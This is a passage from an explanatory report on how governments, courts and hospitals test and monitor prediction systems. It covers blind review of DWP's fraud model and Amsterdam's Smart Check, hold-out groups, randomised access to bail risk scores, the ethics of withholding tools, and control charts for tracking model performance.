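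Fraud is especially open to dispute because it depends on intent. According to the NAO, DWP classes wrong information from a claimant as fraud if fraudulent intent is suspected, and as "claimant error" if DWP believes there was none. The NAO and DWP also disagree about who is responsible for some mistakes. DWP sometimes blames claimants for misreporting income from other benefits, although its own records show what those benefits are. The NAO thinks DWP should count these as official errors. DWP estimated that failing to take account of such income led to overpayments of £62 million in 2025–26 on the benefits it measured. Blinding the reviewers can't settle this kind of disagreement, so they need a rule for such cases before they start.

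### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP uses a version of this design, in which caseworkers review a mix of flagged requests and a control sample without seeing the scores. DWP says it includes low-risk requests in the sample to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor false negatives, the frauds that the model misses.

The department seems to have used similar mixing elsewhere. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* recounts the campaign group's three-year investigation, with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, into an algorithm that scores benefit claims. Foxglove found that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without the scores, and concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews. Hiding the score does protect a review from its influence, but with the advances model,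 the flag still determines who has to go through a review.

DWP's headline result for 2024–25 is that the model was "around 3 times" as effective at identifying fraud risk as the control sample, or 2.9 times to be exact. If the control sample represents all requests, that ratio is PPV divided by the overall rate of fraud, and sensitivity follows from it:

sensitivity = 2.9 × share of requests flagged

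A model that flags 1% of requests would catch about 3% of the fraud, and one that flags 10% would catch 29%, compared with 1% and 10% if requests were picked at random. The model could be clearly better than chance and still miss most fraud, but outsiders can't calculate how much it misses because DWP withholds the scale of its use under an exemption in freedom of information law. The control sample should already allow DWP to estimate the share of unflagged requests that caseworkers would refuse. Parliament would learn more from that estimate, published with its confidence interval, than from the ratio.

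In these figures, fraud still means a request that a caseworker refused. They may therefore include legitimate claimants who couldn't find the right document in time and miss fraudsters with convincing papers. Because caseworkers don't know which requests the model flagged, random mistakes of this kind make the model look worse than it is. Suppose that 10% of flagged requests and 2% of all requests are fraudulent, a ratio of 5. If caseworkers refuse every fraudulent request and 2% of legitimate ones, they will refuse 11.8% of flagged requests and about 4% of all requests, so the measured ratio will be about 3.

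Any mistakes the model learned from caseworkers' past refusals have the opposite effect, and blinding doesn't remove them. DWP could find out which effect is larger by giving a sample of both refused and approved requests to a second team that has more time and doesn't know the first decision.

### Comparing groups of claimants

DWP also used caseworkers' decisions to check whether the model treated groups of claimants differently. In the following table, a ratio of 1 means the group fared the same as its comparison group.

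| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a caseworker refused a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
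| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is startling, but that group accounts for only 0.1% of the requests analysed. People of that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a partner. The figures for people aged 45 to 65 are more worrying, because the model flagged them more often than the comparison group and was right less often when it did.

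For non-UK nationals, the difference in refusals could be due to chance. But if the model flags one group 2.27 times as often and the same share of its flags is correct for each group, it flags that group's legitimate requests more than twice as often. And if caseworkers are harsher on foreign documents, a larger share of that group's flags could be wrong even if refusal rates are equal.

DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios for a group are on the same side of 1, but that test is too easy to pass. The model flagged couples' requests almost as often as those of single claimants, yet caseworkers were 76% less likely to refuse the couples' flagged requests. DWP calls this result consistent, even though a much larger share of the couples' flags did not lead to a refusal.

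All the refusal figures come from flagged requests, so they don't show whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others. The control sample could help, although a group that makes up a tenth of requests would supply only about 40 of every 400 unflagged cases. DWP couldn't compare groups by most protected characteristics, because it analyses its equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of claimants give usable answers, and too few of the flagged claimants did. The only protected characteristic it measured was age, which it can calculate from a date of birth.

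DWP decided to keep using the model and hopes that retraining will reduce the disparities by nationality and age. DWP says it retrains the model when performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment shows a disparity. Both tests, and the outcome data the model learns from, depend on caseworkers' decisions. The control sample could at least supply examples of fraud that the current model misses.

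The 2024–25 results may already be out of date. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to the Public Accounts Committee in July, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is also testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

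### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Before the live pilot, Amsterdam had experts re-examine applications that its model had flagged. Their verdicts had no effect on the cases, so applicants were spared an investigation based on an untested model. But the method Lighthouse Reports describes doesn't include blinding. If the experts received only flagged applications, hiding the flags would not have helped much, because the experts could have worked out that the model had flagged them all.

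The choice of cases to review also limits which kinds of unfairness a city can measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model, before the city reweighted its training data.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Reviews required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | None |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Flagged cases |
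| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Flagged cases |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Flagged and unflagged cases |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others. Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. The fourth measure shows the largest gap in wrongful flags, but a city can calculate it only if it also has reliable verdicts on the applications that the model did not flag.

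The live pilot worked differently. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, an enforcement officer reviewed each application that the model had labelled worthy of investigation and checked whether the label was right. A second officer investigated, and someone from another department made the final decision. The city provided written instructions and training to counter automation bias, but the first officer still knew how the model had labelled the application. Applications without the label went to ordinary benefits staff, so one that the model had wrongly left unlabelled was noticed only if a staff member became suspicious.

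Besides the reversal of the bias by nationality, the pilot showed that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model may have behaved differently on new applications, but the verdicts used to measure its errors were also produced differently. Before the pilot, they came from experts whose conclusions affected nobody. During the pilot, they came from officers who were making live decisions and could see the label. Without blind reviews in both periods, the city couldn't separate a change in the model's errors from a change in how staff judged the cases.

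The city could have kept comparing the model with manual screening by having staff continue to screen the same applications without seeing the label. Blind reviewers would then have judged samples of the applications flagged by both, by only the model, by only the staff and by neither. If the model and the staff each flagged 300 applications that the other did not, and reviewers found that 30% of the model's and 40% of the staff's deserved investigation, the staff would have found 30 more applications that deserved it for the same number of investigations.

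### Random tax audits

Tax authorities have long faced the same problem, because ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns and so reveal little about the rest. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audits a stratified random sample of individual returns and weights the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It uses the findings to update the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits, so the new formula is based partly on returns that the old one would not have picked.

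Some IRS auditors find more undeclared income than others on comparable returns, and the agency uses those differences to estimate how much the others missed. A benefits office could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss in a similar way if it assigned cases to them at random and recorded who judged each one.

Britain's tax authority also runs random enquiries, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something similar for benefits. According to the National Audit Office, DWP directly measures fraud and error in five or six benefits each year and carries forward earlier rates for the others. Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending in 2024–25 to 8.5% in 2025–26, mostly because fraud over earnings fell. But DWP has many controls, and it can't tell from the estimate which of them caused the improvement.

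These samples could still help test a particular model. DWP could run its new model for selecting Universal Credit claims on the claims already sampled for the annual estimate, without showing anyone the scores, and then compare the scores with the verdicts. Since the model did not choose those claims, the comparison would include fraud that it would have missed.

### Michigan's re-examination

Re-examining old decisions can be informative even without a random sample. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraud, and in many cases the software issued the finding with no human involvement. The agency later re-examined tens of thousands of findings and reversed most of them. It reversed a larger share of the findings made by the software alone than of those handled by staff.

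That difference doesn't prove that the staff corrected the software's mistakes, because they may have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud. The re-examination was also not a blind review of the whole caseload. It covered only fraud findings, so the reviewers knew the original decisions and couldn't find fraud that the software had missed. Reviewing fraud findings can still reveal a very high rate of false accusations, and a blind review of 200 of them in the first few months would probably have done so at a fraction of the cost.

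### Cost and burden

If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every one of the 600 cases in the example, they need 600 hours in total, or about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting the third reviewer's time. Separate estimates for six age groups would take roughly six times as long. The cost is small for a system that handles large sums or serious illnesses, but it is less clearly justified for the advances model. Schofield told parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. At £200,000 a year, a review programme would cost £600,000 over the same period, more than a tenth of the savings.

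Reviewing stored scans does not burden patients, but reviewing a benefit claim properly may mean contacting the claimant. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, which people can find stressful or even traumatic. In the worked example, 472 of the 600 people reviewed have done nothing wrong, and 392 of them would not have been reviewed without the random sample. In 1995, the IRS dropped plans for an exhaustive round of random audits after complaints about their cost and intrusiveness.

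A lighter check for unflagged cases would reduce the burden but weaken the measurement. If investigators visit the homes of flagged claimants but only read the files of the others, they will find less fraud among the others even if both groups commit fraud at the same rate. One compromise is to review the files of everyone in the sample first, then use the same written criteria for flagged and unflagged cases to decide who needs a further check.

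Random checks at least spread the burden evenly, because every unflagged claimant has the same small chance of being checked. Under the advances model, by contrast, older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An office can also pay claimants on time and check afterwards, though it may then struggle to recover money from any fraudsters it finds.

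A review that isn't meant to affect the case can still uncover something serious. A radiologist who finds a missed tumour during a blind review can't leave the patient untreated to protect the experiment, so the hospital needs a way to act on the finding at once. It should record the radiologist's verdict first, so that later discussion doesn't alter the measurement.

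## Withholding predictions or randomising decisions

Blind review cannot show whether a patient would have returned to hospital without the follow-up appointment that a prediction prompted. To find that out, an organisation has to handle some live cases differently, by hiding the system's output or randomising part of the decision. Four designs do this, and each can be used to answer a different question.

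| Design | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system logs its predictions, but no operator sees them | How accurate is the system when nobody acts on it? |
| Hold-out group | Operators always handle a small random share of cases without the output | Is the system still accurate now that it is in use? |
| Randomised access | Chance decides which cases or operators get the output | Does showing the output change decisions and results? |
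| Randomised action | Chance decides what to do where either option is acceptable | Does the action work, and what happens without it? |

### Silent running

Silent running, or shadow mode, usually comes before launch. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an example in Britain's National Health Service. The software analysed X-rays from ordinary practice, but radiologists and other clinicians did not see its output. The researchers reviewed the results afterwards. Because care did not change, the hospital trust could approve the work as a service evaluation.

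Live cases are a harder test than old ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that they reflect the real mix of patients, scanners and working routines, which training data may not. If predictions are withheld from staff, they also can't cause automation bias or prompt interventions that change the outcomes being predicted.

Missing outcomes are still a problem in silent running. If the software marks a tumour that the radiologist overlooks, the patient gets no biopsy, and the mark looks like a false alarm until symptoms appear. Silent running therefore works best with long follow-up or blind review. When the outcome that matters takes a long time to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier, correlated outcome.

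*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials differed widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance existed for them. A hospital told that a product has passed a silent trial therefore needs to ask what the trial measured.

Logging a model's predictions without showing them to staff is less informative once another version of the system is live. Suppose a hospital logs a new readmission model's predictions while clinicians act on the old model's. When both models flag a patient and follow-up prevents the readmission, the new model appears to have raised a false alarm. To compare the two models fairly, the hospital needs some patients whose clinicians see neither model's predictions.

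### A permanent hold-out group

A hold-out group is a random sample of cases for which silent running continues after launch. The system still makes and stores a prediction for each case in the group, but the operator decides without it. The group has to be permanent, but the hospital can keep drawing new patients for it, so no patient has to stay in it.

Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year and holds out 5% of them, or 500. Of those, 50 return within a month, and the stored predictions show that the system would have flagged 40 of the 50. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

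1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. The margin depends on the 50 patients who returned, not on the 500 held out. To halve it, the hospital would need 200 such patients, which means holding out 2,000 people or waiting four years. If only 1% of patients returned, a year's hold-out would contain about five of them and reveal almost nothing about sensitivity.

The hospital can also check whether patients do better when clinicians see the predictions. Suppose 10% of held-out patients are readmitted, compared with 8% of the other 9,500. That would be a fifth fewer readmissions with predictions, but the two-point gap has a margin of error of 2.7 points, so it could be due to chance. An even split of 5,000 and 5,000 would cut the margin to 1.1 points. With a 5% hold-out, the hospital can detect a badly failing model within a year, but it needs much longer to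 show that a good one helps.

A hold-out group removes the system's influence on outcomes, but not that of the operators' own treatment choices. Clinicians without the predictions still arrange follow-up for patients who worry them. Suppose they prevent ten readmissions among the 500, all in patients whom the system would also have flagged. Without any follow-up, 60 patients would have returned and the system would have flagged 50 of them, giving a sensitivity of 83% rather than the 80% measured in the hold-out. If 40% of flagged patients would return without follow-up, and unaided clinicians give 30% of them an appointment that halves the risk, the positive predictive value measured in the hold-out will be 34%. The hold-out therefore measures risk under ordinary care, which is often what a hospital wants to know, rather than risk without treatment.

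Clinicians may also apply habits they learned from the system to held-out patients. After a year of seeing high scores for people with heart failure, a doctor may follow up every such patient, with or without a score. The hold-out group then no longer shows what care would be like if the system had never existed. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, suggest having some clinicians treat only held-out patients.

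Randomising clinicians rather than patients provides less information per patient, because patients of the same clinician tend to be treated alike. Suppose a hospital has 20 clinicians who see 500 patients each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between clinicians. If the hospital randomises the clinicians, its 10,000 patients provide only about as much information as 900 patients randomised individually.

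### How many cases to hold out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues were mainly interested in retraining, for which held-out patients provide data that the old model has not biased. The more patients a hospital holds out, the better the next model will be, but the more people go without the current one. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient with a score trained on n held-out patients. The cost can be anything the hospital wants to reduce, such as deaths.

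Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that one size of held-out group minimises the total if extra data improve the score by less and less and a well-trained score is better than none. In typical conditions, the best size grows with the square root of the population. A population four times as large needs twice as many held-out patients, so the share held out falls by half.

They tried the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, which doctors can help to prevent with aspirin. Their imaginary health service covers 400,000 pregnancies over five years and then updates the score. The best hold-out size was 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) by one method and 13,313 by another, both about 3% of pregnancies. Either size led to between 8,100 and 8,200 expected cases of pre-eclampsia, so the exact choice hardly matters. When in doubt,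 they advise choosing a larger group, because each unnecessary held-out patient adds limited harm, while too small a group can leave everyone else with a poor score. They lacked the score's original data and used synthetic data designed to resemble them, so the figures are only a guide.

A group that size would also be useful for monitoring. Around 230 of the 10,271 women would develop pre-eclampsia, which is enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 5 percentage points. But the method holds women out shortly before each update, so that the training data are fresh. A health service that wanted to detect a decline in the second year would have to spread some of the hold-out over the whole period.

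The alternatives are to keep the old score or to retrain it on everyone's records. The paper's model assumes that risks drift gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better care. In that model, the total harm under either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population, because the errors affect everyone who gets a score. It grows more slowly with a well-chosen hold-out and more frequent updates.

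### Showing judges a risk score at random

Randomised access splits cases more evenly than a hold-out does, so it can measure the effect of showing the output. The best-known example outside medicine concerns bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner, acting as judge, either releases the person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

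*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county randomised access. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew which came next.

The first analysis covered 1,891 people's first arrests in the study. Judges demanded cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the PSA and 25.2% without it. There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but only 400 of the cases involved women.

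Although the bail rates were nearly identical, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that judges agreed with the recommendation in 76% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they didn't. To learn whether the extra agreement improved decisions, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem.

Randomisation gets round this when comparing judges with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Judges without the score release 750 of them, of whom 200 commit a new crime. Judges with the score also release 750, of whom 190 commit a new crime, so the score has prevented ten mistaken releases. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. Judges with the score released 560 of these people rather than 550, so they must also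 have demanded bail unnecessarily from ten fewer. The score has therefore prevented 20 errors in all, although nobody knows how many errors either group of judges made.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors. They could estimate the accuracy of the PSA on its own only as a range, because the experiment had no group in which the PSA alone decided. The range was narrow enough to show that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed. Researchers can use the same data to test a system that no court has used, if they can calculate what it would have recommended in each case.

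*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results after two years of follow-up. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, judges released 45% on a signature when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

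Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations, that the PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If the score changed 13% of decisions, and 5% of those people responded, the rate of new crime would change by about 0.65 percentage points. An experiment would need roughly 70,000 hearings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The trial is good evidence that giving Dane County's judges this score did not greatly change results, but not that a better score, or the same score used for a decision with more effect, would be useless.

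The same judges also handled cases with and without the score, so they may have applied what they learned from the score when they didn't have it, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. Imai and colleagues assumed that one case did not affect another and reported evidence for this assumption. Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the printout too, so the trial measured the effect of giving the score to everyone at the hearing.

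A later trial in four Utah counties avoided the second complication. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, with no hearing. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. These judges were harsher than the PSA, and seeing it made them more lenient. They released 24% of defendants without cash bail when they had the score and 18% when they didn't. The published breakdown implies that about 17% of defendants whose judges had the score were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 16% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the score improved decisions depends largely on how much harm one thinks unnecessary bail does.

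The modest shifts in both places are typical. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Randomising the action

Randomised access shows what happens when operators get the output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the actions they then take, because they still choose whom to treat. To measure an action's effect, an organisation can randomise the action in cases where it would accept either option.

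Suppose a hospital has 500 follow-up appointments for 1,000 patients with a predicted readmission risk of about 30%, and it assigns the appointments by lottery. If 30% of the patients without an appointment are readmitted and 15% of those with one are, follow-up halves the risk in this group, and the 30% rate confirms that the predictions were right. The margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 5 points. The result applies only to patients at medium risk. Doctors would not leave the sickest patients' care to a lottery, so the hospital still wouldn't know how well follow-up works for them.

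A bank can use the same idea to estimate how many of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted. If it approves a random 100 of the 1,000 applicants just below its cut-off and 12 default, about 12% of all 1,000 would probably have defaulted, give or take 6 percentage points. The bank loses money on the loans that default, and borrowers who can't repay are worse off too. DWP also randomises an action, the check before payment, in its control referrals.

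Courts can't decide bail at random, but some assign cases to judges more or less at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe studies that compare defendants who got strict judges with those who got lenient ones. The Utah researchers instead obtained the files the judges had read, including the police officer's account of each arrest, so that they could compare similar defendants who received different decisions. This comparison works only if the judges relied on nothing outside the files that also predicts crime. That is easier to believe in Utah, where there was no hearing, than in Dane County, where judges also heard from lawyers.

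### Is it right to withhold a helpful tool?

One objection is that if a tool helps, withholding its predictions harms the people whose cases are held out. They don't benefit from better monitoring later, and they may not know they are in the held-out group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that the practice looks "ethically tenuous" in medicine.

One reply is that organisations often don't know whether a tool helps. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that about two fifths of AI tools tested in clinical trials failed to outperform standard care. Even an accurate tool can fail to help patients. Software that finds more abnormalities on cancer scans may only cause anxiety and unnecessary tests if most of the abnormalities are harmless. While a tool's benefit is uncertain, patients for whom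 it is withheld may be better off than those for whom it is used.

This reply is weaker once a good trial has found a benefit. In the Swedish MASAI trial, breast screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI support than without it. To measure the software's sensitivity to within 11 percentage points, a clinic would need a hold-out group with about 50 cancers, or about 7,400 women. If the Swedish results applied, screening that group without the software would miss about ten cancers that the software would have helped find. Because the clinic could measure sensitivity by blind review instead, withholding is much harder to defend for diagnoses than for forecasts.

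Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue instead that the score becomes less accurate for everyone without a hold-out group, so giving everyone the score can cause more harm overall than withholding it from a few. On their pre-eclampsia figures, going without the score would lead to perhaps 15 to 35 extra cases among the women held out, out of more than 8,000 in the whole population. Someone who thinks a doctor owes each patient the best available care won't be satisfied by a comparison of totals. They accept that a hold-out is ruled out wherever it would be unacceptable for even one patient to lack a score, and consider it easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

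The objection also depends on the person being helped by the score. A benefit claimant whom a fraud model would have flagged is better off in the hold-out group, because their payment is not delayed. Taxpayers bear the cost of any missed fraud.

Organisations can reduce the harm through a staged roll-out. If a hospital group can install a tool in only two hospitals a month, it can draw lots for the order and compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting. Nobody waits longer than the installation schedule requires, but the comparison ends when the last hospital gets the tool. Dane County's comparison ended in much the same way. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report came four years later and found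 no benefit.

A hold-out can also shrink as evidence builds up. A hospital might begin by holding out half its patients, drop to 5% once the tool has clearly reduced readmissions, and go lower still if the results stay steady. It should compare patients within each period, or weight them by their chance of being held out, because otherwise a bad winter during the first phase could look like an effect of the tool. A large hospital system can hold out a smaller percentage than a small one and get the same precision, because precision depends on the number of events.

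Stopping rules specify in advance when the hospital must stop withholding predictions because the tool clearly helps, or withdraw the tool because it clearly harms. The rules have to allow for repeated checks, because a hospital that tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level has about a 14% chance of finding one even if the tool makes no difference. Testing at about the 1.6% level each time brings the overall chance back to 5%. If the tool proves helpful, keeping a very small hold-out would let the hospital notice if the benefit later disappeared, though detecting this might take years.

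## Statistical alarms that track performance over time

Blind reviews and hold-out groups produce new results every week, and someone has to decide when a run of bad ones is unlikely to be chance. A hospital that tested each week's results at the usual 5% level would have two or three false alarms a year. One that waited for a full year of data could leave a faulty system in use for months. Control charts, which factories have long used to spot machines drifting out of adjustment, address this problem by tracking a running statistic and raising an alarm when it crosses a preset limit.

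### How a control chart works

Blind reviewers at a hospital might check a random sample of a system's flags and normally find 20% of them wrong. To detect quickly if that share doubles, the hospital keeps a running total that starts at 0 and never goes below it. Each wrong flag adds 2 and each correct one subtracts 1. When 20% of flags are wrong, ten flags add 4 and subtract 8 on average, so the total keeps falling back to 0. When 40% are wrong, ten flags add 8 and subtract 6 on average, so the total climbs. The hospital investigates when the total reaches 12.

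In this invented run, C is a correct flag, W is a wrong one, and the system gets worse after the fifth flag.

| Flag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | C | C | W | C | C | W | W | C | W | W | C | W | W | C | W | W |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

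The alarm comes at flag 16, so the detection delay is 11 flags. Statisticians call the total a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and write it as

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is 1 if flag t is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and k is the error rate at which the total neither rises nor falls on average. Here k is one third, and the table multiplies everything by three to avoid fractions. Without the floor at 0, a system with a long good record would build up a large negative total, and a new fault would have to cancel it before the chart reacted.

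A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If the total is at 0 when the error rate rises, the averages for this chart are as follows.

| Limit | Flags between false alarms | Flags needed to detect a rise to 40% wrong | Flags needed to detect a rise to 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,650 | 41 | 136 |
| 15 | 6,400 | 55 | 236 |
| 19 | 38,000 | 74 | 444 |

If reviewers check ten flags a week, a limit of 12 produces a false alarm about every three years and detects a doubling of errors in about four weeks. A rise to 30% takes much longer to detect because it is below k, so the total tends to fall and reaches the limit only after a chance run of errors. A hospital that wants to detect smaller changes should choose a lower k and either accept more false alarms or pay for more reviews.

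### Charts for predictions that people act on

This chart suits facts that a reviewer can check afterwards. When a model makes forecasts, interventions can change the outcome, so a chart of recorded readmissions may raise an alarm just because clinicians have started acting on good predictions. In their paper on feedback loops, Feng and colleagues compared several charts that correct for this. Their example is a readmission model that gives two risk estimates for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without.

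They considered three criteria for acceptable performance. The positive and negative predictive values in the table are those the model would have if every patient received the same treatment.

| Criterion | When the model fails it | What a chart needs if it uses ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | A value falls below its preset minimum | An initial period for learning how clinicians treat patients, positivity, and no unmeasured causes of treatment |
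| Subgroup predictive values | A value falls below the minimum for any named group | The same, plus a minimum for each group |
| No over-confidence | Risk estimates are more extreme than the true risk, by more than a set tolerance, for any kind of patient | No unmeasured causes of treatment |

Average predictive values are the easiest measure to explain, and hospitals have often used them to approve the model. But they can stay level while one group's results get worse and another's improve. Checking each group separately reveals this, though it also creates more chances for a false alarm, so each comparison must meet a stricter standard.

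A risk estimate is over-confident if it is too far from 50%. If the model predicts an 80% risk and 70% of such patients return, it fails a check with a tolerance of 2 points. If it predicts 60% and 90% return, it passes, although it has badly underestimated their risk. A hospital worried about such underestimates would need an additional check.

The data can come from ordinary practice, where clinicians choose the treatment, or from an experiment that randomises it. The naive chart uses data from ordinary practice without correction. It calculates predictive values from the patients who got each treatment, as if clinicians had assigned the treatments at random.

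### Inverse probability weighting

The charts for predictive values use inverse probability weighting to correct the recorded data, giving more weight to patients who were less likely to get the treatment they got. Suppose the model flags 500 patients, half of them frail. Without follow-up, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would return, so the true positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. Clinicians leave 10% of the frail patients and 50% of the others without follow-up.

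| Flagged patients | Number | Without follow-up | Of those, readmitted | Weight | Weighted readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 250 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Others | 250 | 125 | 25 | 2 | 50 |

Among the 150 patients without follow-up, 40 are readmitted, which gives a PPV of 27%. A frail patient had a one in ten chance of going without follow-up, so each one who did counts as ten patients. The weighted total is 200 readmissions among 500 patients, which gives the correct PPV of 40%.

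In a randomised experiment, the hospital sets these chances, so it knows the weights. With ordinary records, it has to estimate the weights during an initial period when clinicians use the model but the chart isn't yet running. If clinicians later trust the model more, the weights become wrong, so Feng and colleagues suggest watching for changes in treatment patterns as well.

As with the correction for verification bias, unrecorded influences can make the result wrong. If clinicians follow up patients who seem confused, but nobody records the confusion, the patients without follow-up will be healthier than they appear from their records, and the weighted PPV will be too low.

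When clinicians defer strongly to the model, some kinds of patient have almost no chance of going untreated, which threatens positivity. If clinicians left only five of the frail patients (2%) without follow-up, each would have a weight of 50, and one readmission more or fewer among them would change the estimated PPV by 10 percentage points. Feng and colleagues note that violations of positivity become more likely as the algorithm becomes more accurate, so the correction may fail for the most accurate systems.

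The over-confidence chart compares each patient's outcome with the model's estimate for the treatment that patient received. It doesn't use these weights, so rare treatments don't make it unstable, but it provides little information about them. If nearly everyone gets follow-up, the chart will take a long time to show that the estimates without follow-up have become inaccurate. Many real models also give only one risk estimate, and the hospital can't use this method for treated patients unless it knows what treatment that estimate assumes.

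### How the charts performed

Feng and colleagues compared the charts on simulated patients. In each of twelve settings, the link between patients' characteristics and their readmission risk changed suddenly at case 500. The settings differed in which treatment was affected, whether the change was 10 or 20 percentage points, and whether it affected everyone, a group monitored by the charts, or a group that only partly overlapped with the monitored one. Each chart ran for 4,000 cases, with a limit meant to keep the chance of any false alarm over that period to 10%. The simple chart of wrong flags described above would need a limit of 19 to meet the same standard.

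The naive chart raised the alarm soonest when the change affected everyone, partly because clinicians' use of the model had lowered the recorded PPV before anything went wrong. It was among the slowest in other settings. A hospital that saw only the fast results might conclude that the chart needed no correction.

Among the corrected charts, the over-confidence chart consistently detected changes best, and its lead tended to be greater when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two charts was always better than the other. The subgroup chart's advantage depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a monitored group.

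The over-confidence chart's lead may be partly due to the type of change that Feng and colleagues simulated. According to their appendix, each change moved the true risks towards 50%, which made the model's estimates over-confident. If a change had made the estimates too cautious, this chart would have had nothing to detect. However, it still did better even though they set the limits for the other two criteria in a way that made those charts more sensitive than usual.

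Randomised data helped only in some settings. The randomisation still favoured the treatment the model recommended, but less strongly than clinicians did in ordinary practice. By the simulation's formula, if the model predicted that one option would lower a patient's risk by 50 points, clinicians would choose it 95% of the time and the randomisation would assign it 73% of the time. A patient who got the other option would have a weight of about 21 in the ordinary records and about 4 in the experiment.

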